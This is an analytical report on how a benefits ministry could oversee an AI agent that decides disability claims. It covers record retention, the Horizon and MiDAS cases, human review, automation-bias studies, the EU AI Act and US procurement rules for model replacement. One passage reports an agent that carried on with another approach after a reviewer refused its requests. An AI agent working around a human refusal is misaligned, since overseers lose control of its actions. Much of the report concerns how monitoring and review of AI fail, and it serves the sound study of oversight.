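When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data, including backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy, but it can destroy evidence. The benefits ministry's first contract ends after five years, and the refusal came late in the second year. A supplier under this clause would therefore delete its copy of the log about three years after the refusal and four years before the appeal.

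| Rule | Material | How long it must survive |
|---|---|---|
| US intermediary records | Material used to create a later record | Until the later record exists |
| US transitory records | Records needed for under 180 days, with no legal or financial purpose | Until no longer needed |
| EU AI Act, logs | Logs under the control of the provider or user | A period appropriate to the purpose, at least six months |
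| EU AI Act, documentation | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years from the system's launch |
| GSAR 552.239-7001 | Government data held by the supplier | Deleted when the contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise |
| The refused claim | Everything needed to reconstruct the decision | At least seven years, until the appeal is over |

A ministry can keep the evidence for long enough under these rules, but they do not guarantee that it will. The ministry has to copy the supplier's logs into its own system soon after each decision and set a retention period for them that matches the benefit. It could keep a compact record of each decision for as long as the award or refusal can be challenged, and delete bulkier material, such as repeated copies of the same guidance, once one copy is filed.

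### The Post Office Horizon case

Records are of little use to people who cannot examine them. In 1999 the state-owned British Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them liable for many losses. When Horizon recorded more money than there was in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

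Horizon used no AI, and its faults were ordinary software errors. In October 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen froze, and the subpostmaster pressed the key several times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A hash chain would have preserved the three duplicates along with the correct entry.

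Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of their changes could look like the subpostmaster's own work. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. Fujitsu kept a separate store of detailed transaction data that could have helped settle many disputes, but subpostmasters had no direct access to it. The Post Office had to request extracts, and in many cases it prosecuted without requesting them.

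Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked for more data from Horizon and argued that the trial would be unfair without it. The judge let the case go ahead, and Misra, who was pregnant, received a 15-month prison sentence.

A change in English law made such cases harder to defend. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal because the requirement was burdensome and, it believed, most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000, while Horizon was still reaching branches. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.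 If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster could hardly find evidence of a fault without the system's error reports and transaction data, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

That evidence reached a court only when 555 claimants sued as a group. In December 2019 the Post Office settled with them for £57.75 million, and a few days later Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

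The presumption that computers work correctly remained in law after the convictions were quashed. The Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reforming it between January and April 2025, but Parliament had not replaced it by early 2026. Reform is difficult because computers now produce some of the evidence in almost every criminal case. The ministry suggested concentrating on evidence generated by software and excluding ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. An agent's log would presumably count as software-generated evidence and need more scrutiny.

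The criminal presumption would not govern an ordinary benefit appeal, but it could apply if the ministry prosecuted a claimant for fraud based on the agent's log. "Working properly" is also hard to define for an agent. Horizon was clearly malfunctioning when it recorded one delivery four times, but an agent that misreads one medical report in a hundred may be performing as well as it did in the tests the ministry accepted.

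A disability claimant may be in an even worse position than a subpostmaster, who at least knew how much cash was in the till. The claimant does not know which documents the agent opened or what information it took from them. If the ministry sends its log and the retrieved medical report with the refusal letter, the claimant can compare the two and find the distance the agent misread within days, while the model is still running and the official who approved the refusal is still in the job.

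## Human review of an agent's work

The claimant had to find the mistake because no official opened the medical report before the ministry sent the refusal. An official could have caught it in seconds by comparing the report's 20 metres with the agent's 200. Most organisations that use agents rely on people for such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. M-25-21 also makes human oversight a minimum practice for high-impact AI. But a promise of human review does not specify which cases people will check, or whether they will check them before or after a decision takes effect.

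### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can stop | What the reviewer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One proposed step, often with little of the surrounding case | Any step, before it happens | Earlier steps, if the software has an undo function |
| Approval of risky actions only | A proposed refusal or payment, ideally with the evidence | The decision, but not the searches and notes behind it | The agent's draft, which has no legal effect yet |
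| Sampling afterwards | A finished case and its log | Nothing in that case, though the results may justify stopping the agent | The decision, if the law allows the ministry to reopen it |
| Intervention on alarm | The event that set off the alarm, and the agent's current state | The rest of the run | Only completed steps that other systems can undo |

Requiring officials to approve every action would have done little to help this claimant, although it appears to give the most control. At 12 requests per claim, officials would face 24,000 approvals a day, which would take about 133 hours at 20 seconds each. The request to open the medical report would have looked proper. The agent made its mistake afterwards, while reading the report, and reading does not trigger a request for approval.

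An agent may keep working after a reviewer refuses a step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still within the limit they had intended. In a benefits system, a reviewer's refusal should pause the claim and pass it to a person.

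*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes concentrating human attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where an action affects people other than the user. For the benefit agent, that means just before a refusal or a payment. The official needs to see the medical report itself, because the agent's summary would repeat the figure of 200 metres.

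Checking a sample of past decisions can't prevent the errors in them, but it can measure how often the agent is wrong. An alarm takes little staff time until it goes off, but it only catches faults that someone anticipated. If an agent records a wrong distance with no sign of doubt, for example, the log looks normal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system in which AI flags likely errors in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, and staff check the flagged cases. Only 21 jurisdictions reached the target, even if the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

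### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 is mainly about how companies design high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight must suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some measures into the product and identifies others for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to

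- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article does not require an official to approve each decision, or set a minimum for the share of cases that people review or the time they spend. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, and even then the law may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum. A ministry might therefore try to comply by reviewing a small sample of cases and providing a stop button, but it would struggle to show that this suited an agent that refuses disability claims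 based on medical evidence. It would also have to define a safe state for when the agent is stopped, which could mean that unfinished claims go to an official and existing payments continue.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses the difficulty of enforcing Article 14's duty on awareness of automation bias. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn caseworkers about relying too much on the agent, but the ministry decides whether they get two minutes or fifteen to review each file. Like the logging duties, Article 14 will apply to benefit systems from December 2027.

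### How many reviewers the ministry needs

Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes, each reviewer works seven hours a day, and the agent gets 0.5% of claims wrong, or 10 a day. For the last column, suppose also that reviewers notice half of the errors in the files they read.

| Share reviewed | Cases a day | Hours a day | Reviewers | Errors caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 500 | about 71 | 5 |
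| 10% | 200 | 50 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | less than 1 | 0.05 |

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wants agents to do the work and report back, under conditions that include minimal privileges for agents, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, instead favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and said "you are still responsible for the consequences".

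Rojas is right that few agencies could find 71 reviewers for one agent. But Rojas's safeguards protect networks and would not catch an agent that misread a report it had permission to open. Phogat's point about responsibility applies whatever the agency's budget. An agency that is short of staff can give the agent fewer decisions to make. If 30% of claims end in refusal, the ministry could have officials review all 600 refusals a day and only a sample of the approvals. Reviewing the refusals would take about 21 reviewers.

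An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 claims a day, the first system would need 28 reviewers and the second 21. A ministry should therefore ask suppliers how much review their agents need to reach a given level of reliability, which for benefits would have to be far above 76%.

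### What a sample can find

Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of errors a reviewer notices and n the number of cases in the sample. The chance that a given case contains an error and the reviewer catches it is pd. If cases are independent, the chance of catching at least one error is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Suppose an agent makes about 2,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.5%, and reviewers check a random sample of 200. The chance that they find at least one error that day is about 63% if they never miss an error and 39% if they miss half. So on most days, reviewers who miss half would report no errors, even though about 10 people received a wrong decision.

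Sampling works even less well for rare faults. Suppose the agent misreads a form that only one small clinic uses, and the error affects one claim in 10,000, or 50 people a year. Even with perfect reviewers, a day's sample has only a 2% chance of catching one of these claims. A year's samples would include about five, which could easily look like unrelated slips unless reviewers recorded which clinic each report came from.

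A large, sudden change is easier to find. In a month of 20 working days, reviewers who notice half of all errors would catch about 10 in their 4,000 cases. If a software update doubled the error rate, they would catch about 20 the next month, which would rarely happen by chance. But if the error rate doubled gradually over a year, the expected number caught would rise by less than one a month, while the count typically varies by about three by chance. The ministry would therefore have to compare each month with the results at launch rather than with the previous month.

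Even then, the ministry sees only pd, the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate. If the agent's error rate doubles while tired reviewers go from catching half of the errors to catching a quarter, they will still catch 10 a month. To measure the detection rate separately, the ministry can add test files with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers find only five of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is roughly 25%, and the ministry can estimate that 4,000 cases with 10 catches contained about 40 errors.

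### Evidence on automation bias and fading attention

Recent experiments suggest that it may be realistic to assume reviewers miss half of all errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they resolved only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 on those where they did not.

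A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 later cases came from only six people, and across all tasks an earlier visible failure made no difference. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners resolving 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a benefits ministry should choose reviewers who know medical evidence and disability law over people who are used to the software.

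Frequent approval requests make human review less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the developer website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product and published the results when it made automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

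The decline during a session fits much older research. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for brief signals become less likely to detect them as time passes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of studies that followed. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous monitoring.

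Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose to have the agent ask, and they allowed 60%, even though they saw only about 11 prompts instead of 18. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why the second group allowed more. A ministry still has reason to test whether officials scrutinise the few actions it marks as risky.

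Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People working with the agent got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, although they could read its steps and view screenshots. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

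Workload also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. A benefits office could create the same problem if officials could approve a refusal with one click but had to write a page to overturn it. The study also found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors, and that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

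Bonuses also become less useful as AI improves. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, an official who approves everything unread will be nearly as accurate as one who finds every error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows mathematically that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers working at all grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Planted errors would help here too, because they reveal who is reading the files.

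There is evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine that did, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Disability assessors might therefore do better than the participants in most of these experiments. But few studies have followed reviewers at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that existing research is largely conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks.

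Another AI system could review every case without fatigue, but it can also check too little. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts based on company accounts, 30% of which contained an error. When the experimenters told it that only 3% contained one, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. In another test, it caught 32% of errors when allowed one lookup and all of them when allowed nine. A ministry that uses an AI reviewer should therefore set a minimum number of checks and still have people read a sample of the cases it passes.

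Short shifts and varied tasks should help human reviewers stay attentive. The ministry could also have the official enter the walking distance from the medical report before the screen shows the agent's figure. An official who had typed 20 would then have seen that the agent's figure was 200.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's experience shows both the benefits and the limits of human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS, which was not an AI agent, to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the 62,784 cases that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

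| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, on which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, but this does not prove that investigators halved the error rate. The system did not refer cases at random, and those it referred may have been stronger or weaker than the rest. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had not intended fraud but had still received benefits they were not due. The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million.

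A reversal rate of 44% is still very high for fraud accusations that an investigator had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of it. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked while claiming benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, but until then an investigator could follow the agency's method correctly and still confirm a false accusation. In another 15%, the agency managed to reach the claimant and obtained new information that a reviewer would not have found by reading only the file.

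*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that people stay in control by checking results when the important choices were already made in the system's design. Michigan's investigators saw individual cases, but the fault was in a method that applied to thousands. Reviewers therefore need a way to challenge the rule itself. If several of them overturn refusals for the same reason, the responsible official should have to examine the rule and pause the decisions that depend on it.

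### Fitting review into a public body

Many public bodies are not organised for continuous supervision. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Separate units dealt with data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at events such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment. The units generally did not monitor projects after approving them. Several interviewees described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some had reduced a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it.

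An agent that makes decisions all day does not fit this pattern, because its errors may appear long after the last approval. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the supervision, with some central oversight remaining. Caseworkers can recognise a strange disability decision sooner than a data protection officer can. But the interviewees said that staff outside digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as another burden. Six interviews in one country, all with people from an AI course the lead author co-ordinated, cannot establish how common these problems are. They do suggest that a ministry should reduce caseworkers' other duties when it makes them supervisors.

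Those caseworkers also depend on what the supplier built. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks). They recorded how clearly each document described how to control an agent and correct its actions.

| What the document describes | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
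| Traces or monitoring of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A route for people to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

Many documents mentioned human review without saying when it happened or what evidence the reviewer received. The only clear route for contesting an action came from general work on AI design, not from a description of a working agent.

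These counts do not measure how many agents lack such controls, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, one person did the coding, and suppliers may have controls they do not publish. Many of the research papers were also written for other purposes. But a ministry that reads only the public material could easily buy an agent with excellent logs and no suitable point at which an official can stop the refusal of a claim. Before signing a contract, the ministry should have the supplier demonstrate that point on a real type of claim, including what happens to the claim after the official stops the refusal.

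Review may also weaken over the years, even if the software does not change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI degrades the critical thinking that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure caseworkers, but the benefits ministry illustrates the risk. Its first reviewers had decided disability claims themselves before the agent arrived, but by the ninth year many of their successors may never have decided one without it. The ministry can preserve the skill by having each reviewer decide a few claims a week from the original documents and only then compare those decisions with the agent's.

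## Replacing models and losing suppliers

By the ninth year, the ministry's reviewers are checking a different agent from the one that refused the claim. The service has the same name, but it runs on its sixth model, from its second supplier, and engineers have rewritten the agent's instructions many times. An approval from the first year is therefore weak evidence about the current agent.

The ministry makes some of these changes itself and can decide which of them need a new approval. Suppliers control others, including when they retire a model. A political dispute can also cut agencies off from a supplier with little warning, as happened in the US government in 2026.

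### What can change under the same name

An agent consists of a model and everything the ministry has connected to it, and a change to any part can alter its decisions.

| Part | A change in the benefits service | Review it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires one version and offers another | A full replacement test and a new approval |
| Prompt | An engineer tells the agent to keep its summaries of medical reports short | A run of the standard test cases, and a new approval if any decisions change |
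| Tools | The agent used to draft refusals and can now enter them | A check of legal authority and a new approval |
| Data | A hospital starts giving walking distances in yards | A test on that hospital's files |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note that one clinic tends to exaggerate | An official's approval before the note affects other claims |
| Surrounding policy | Parliament changes the qualifying distance, or the ministry stops reviewing refusals | A legal check and a new approval, even if the software is the same |

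A supplier would normally announce a new model, but the other changes can happen without anyone thinking of them as changes to the agent. The instruction to write short summaries might lead the agent to leave out how far the claimant can walk on a bad day. Stored memory is especially hard to control because the agent adds to it during ordinary work, so no launch date prompts a test. A change in the law can also make unchanged software unlawful, as happened with Australia's automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments.

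The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to establish, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For benefit systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

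Letting the agent enter refusals would probably be a substantial modification if the provider had assessed it only for drafting them. It is less clear whether replacing the model would be one. A supplier might say in the first assessment that it plans to install later versions, then argue that every replacement was planned. The Act's exemption for systems that keep learning suggests that this argument is weak. The exemption covers only changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance, and nobody can determine the performance of a model that does not exist yet.

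The ministry can also become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought. A new qualifying distance might not count as a substantial modification, because it changes the law and not the system. However, public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and update that assessment when relevant facts change, as they would if the review of refusals ended.

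*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is a voluntary guide for American state and local agencies, published by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. It treats sorting changes by type and deciding how each type is reviewed as part of governing an agent. The playbook is for people who build agents, including those who assemble other companies' agents and connectors into a new workflow, and not for organisations that buy a finished chatbot for all their staff. Cressman accepts that small teams may not manage every recommendation, and advises them to start with the ones that matter most for their agent's risks, record what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. A small benefits office could therefore use a lighter review for edits to the prompt, as long as it recorded that choice.

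Small changes can add up. Ten minor updates that each raised the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point could take it from 1% to 2% without any single test detecting a difference. The ministry should compare each new version with the last one it fully approved, not only with the one just before it.

### The scope and reach of the American procurement clause

A ministry that rents its model learns of many changes only if the contract requires the supplier to report them. The General Services Administration's procurement clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, includes such requirements. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors owe the government when they use AI on federal contracts.

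According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if contractors use the model only in their own internal systems. It would cover an agency that bought the benefit agent, but normally not one that hired consultants who drafted their report with a chatbot.

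The clause overrides commercial terms, including "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by pressing a button. A supplier whose standard terms allow it to replace a model without notice cannot rely on those terms against the agency. But the clause does not change the contractor's own agreement with the company that makes the model, so the contractor has to persuade that company to accept the clause as well.

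The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data under the contract. Procurement lawyers call this "flow-down". The definition of a subcontractor includes any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. A model company that received claimants' medical reports through its software interface would count as a subcontractor, even if it had never dealt with the agency.

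The contractor must make its best efforts to choose and oversee these subcontractors carefully. It must also notify the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. Smaller violations do not require this notice, so the agency and the contractor should agree in advance on what counts as material. For a benefits service, this should include an unannounced change of model.

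### Time to test a successor

As Zava describes paragraph (i) of the clause, a contractor that plans to discontinue or replace a model must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The overlap is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

"Reasonable efforts" makes this weaker than a guarantee, because a contractor who tries and fails has not necessarily broken the clause. The distinction between major and minor versions is another weakness. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, contained the same two periods but defined neither term, and suppliers number their own versions. A supplier could halve the testing time by calling its new model 5.1 instead of 6. An agency could instead define a major version in the contract as one that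 changes more than a stated share of decisions on a fixed set of cases.

The contractor's duty is lighter if a third party controls the retirement, as when the contractor builds its agent on another company's model. The contractor must then pass on the third party's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

The contractor must also report any material change that makes the system less accurate or truthful, or weakens its safeguards. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. The notice is due within seven calendar days after the contractor identifies the change, but the contractor may not identify it until long after it took effect. The benefits ministry could decide another 10,000 claims in those seven days.

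An agency may have little time to replace a model that is being retired. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. The table shows how the clause's timing would apply to an agency that used the older model through a contractor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Date in the identifier of the version that is to retire |
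| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic gives developers 61 days' notice |
| 7 October | Last day for the contractor to pass on the notice |
| 31 October | Last day to begin a 30-day comparison |
| 30 November | The model retires |

The agency would have 24 days after hearing of the retirement to choose test cases, free up reviewers and connect the successor to its systems. It would have to repeat this work about every 14 months if later models lasted as long as this one. OpenAI also scheduled a 30 November shutdown for Evals, its service for testing models. An agency that kept its test cases only in a supplier's tool could lose them just when it needed them, so it should store the cases and past results itself.

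### How many cases a replacement test needs

Paragraph (j) gives the government the right to run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the deployed system matters because the supplier's demonstration of a new model would not include the ministry's prompt, its document search or its connection to the payment system.

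Suppose the current model gets 2% of claims wrong. If its successor gets 3% wrong, the ministry will make 5,000 more mistakes a year. The test should be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, which statisticians call 80% power. It should also have no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the two models are equally accurate. With a separate random sample for each model, the number of cases per model is approximately

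n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit, and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases.

Someone has to judge each result independently, because the ministry cannot use the agent's own answer as the standard. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing takes 950 hours for each model and 1,900 for both. A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, so the ministry would need 13 full-time reviewers. A 15-day window would require about 25.

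A much smaller test, with 500 cases per model, would give the ministry only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that the new model was safe to use.

### Using the same cases for both models

The ministry can save most of this work by giving both models the same cases. Some claims are difficult for any model, so the two will make some of the same mistakes, and those mistakes reveal nothing about which model is worse. Suppose half of the old model's errors are also errors for the new one. About 2,400 cases would then be enough, with these expected results:

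| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 2,304 | 48 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 24 |

A reviewer who works out the correct answer to each claim can check both models against it, so the whole test takes 600 hours instead of 1,900.

If the only possible results are approval and refusal, the ministry can save even more of its reviewers' time. When the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so a computer can set those cases aside. That leaves 72 disagreements, which reviewers can judge in 18 hours. If the models were equally accurate, each should be right in about half of the disagreements, and a split of 48 to 24 against the new model would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests.

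This method depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, the ministry would again need about 3,800 cases, though each would serve both models. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer, since they may trust the one they are used to. The ministry should also run the old model twice on the same cases. The share of answers that differ between the two runs shows how many disagreements to expect from chance alone.

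If reviewers check only the claims on which the two models disagree, they miss the 24 that both models got wrong. The test can show that the new model is no worse than the old one, but not that either is good enough. Reviewers still have to check some of the claims on which the models agree, including some refusals, because wrongly refusing a claim does the most harm.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 5% of claims include handwritten reports, and the error rate for those claims goes from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises only to 2.4%. Among 2,400 cases, about 120 would include handwritten reports, and the expected errors in those cases would rise from about two to 12. The ministry would see the problem if it reported those cases separately. It should choose such groups before the test, because with enough groups, one will look worse by chance.

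Zava also suggests comparing failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task. After a successful test, the ministry could let the new model decide 5% of live claims while the old one handles the rest. This may reveal faults that the old files did not, and the ministry can go back to the old model until it is retired.

The clause does not require the supplier to keep the old model running if the new one fails. The ministry's best response may be to withdraw the new agent's permission to enter refusals and limit it to gathering documents until someone fixes the fault. Infrastructure requires stronger safety evidence than these tests provide.

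### Suppliers' objections and three versions of the clause

GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 before it issued the final clause, and the drafts drew many objections. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that a contractor using another company's model often learns of a change only when that company publishes release notes. The Coalition asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. The five-day rule for third-party retirements partly meets this objection, because the five days start when the contractor receives the news.

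The June draft also required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, such as a new model. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, objected that companies update cloud services continuously. It warned that waiting 30 days for an urgent security patch would leave government systems exposed to a known weakness, and proposed that suppliers install such patches at once and notify the agency afterwards. That exception makes sense, but the alliance also wanted to exempt routine performance improvements, which would be a mistake. A model that reads documents better on average may read one hospital's reports worse, and the supplier cannot know that without the ministry's files.

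The June draft's rules on government testing were also contentious, because they let agencies keep their test data and methods secret unless they used the results to terminate a contract. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, argued that secrecy would raise the cost of government contracts, and the Business Software Alliance complained that suppliers could not build products to meet a standard they had not seen. Agencies have a good reason for secrecy, because a supplier that knew the test questions could tune its product to them. Agencies could still publish the kinds of cases and the pass mark in advance, show the supplier the cases it failed, and replace those cases before the next test.

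Other objections concerned flow-down, the passing of contract duties to suppliers further down the chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the June draft's duties reached developers and others who might not be party to the main contract. The AI chipmaker Nvidia said the draft would place duties on publishers of free models who never received government data. Will quotes Nvidia's view that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause takes roughly that approach.

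| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The contract is for AI capabilities | A language model will process government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and its data goes in or comes out |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Duties depend on each company's role, such as developer or integrator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
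| Access to a successor | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days |
| Violations to report within 72 hours | None, apart from security incidents | Any known failure to comply | Material violations |
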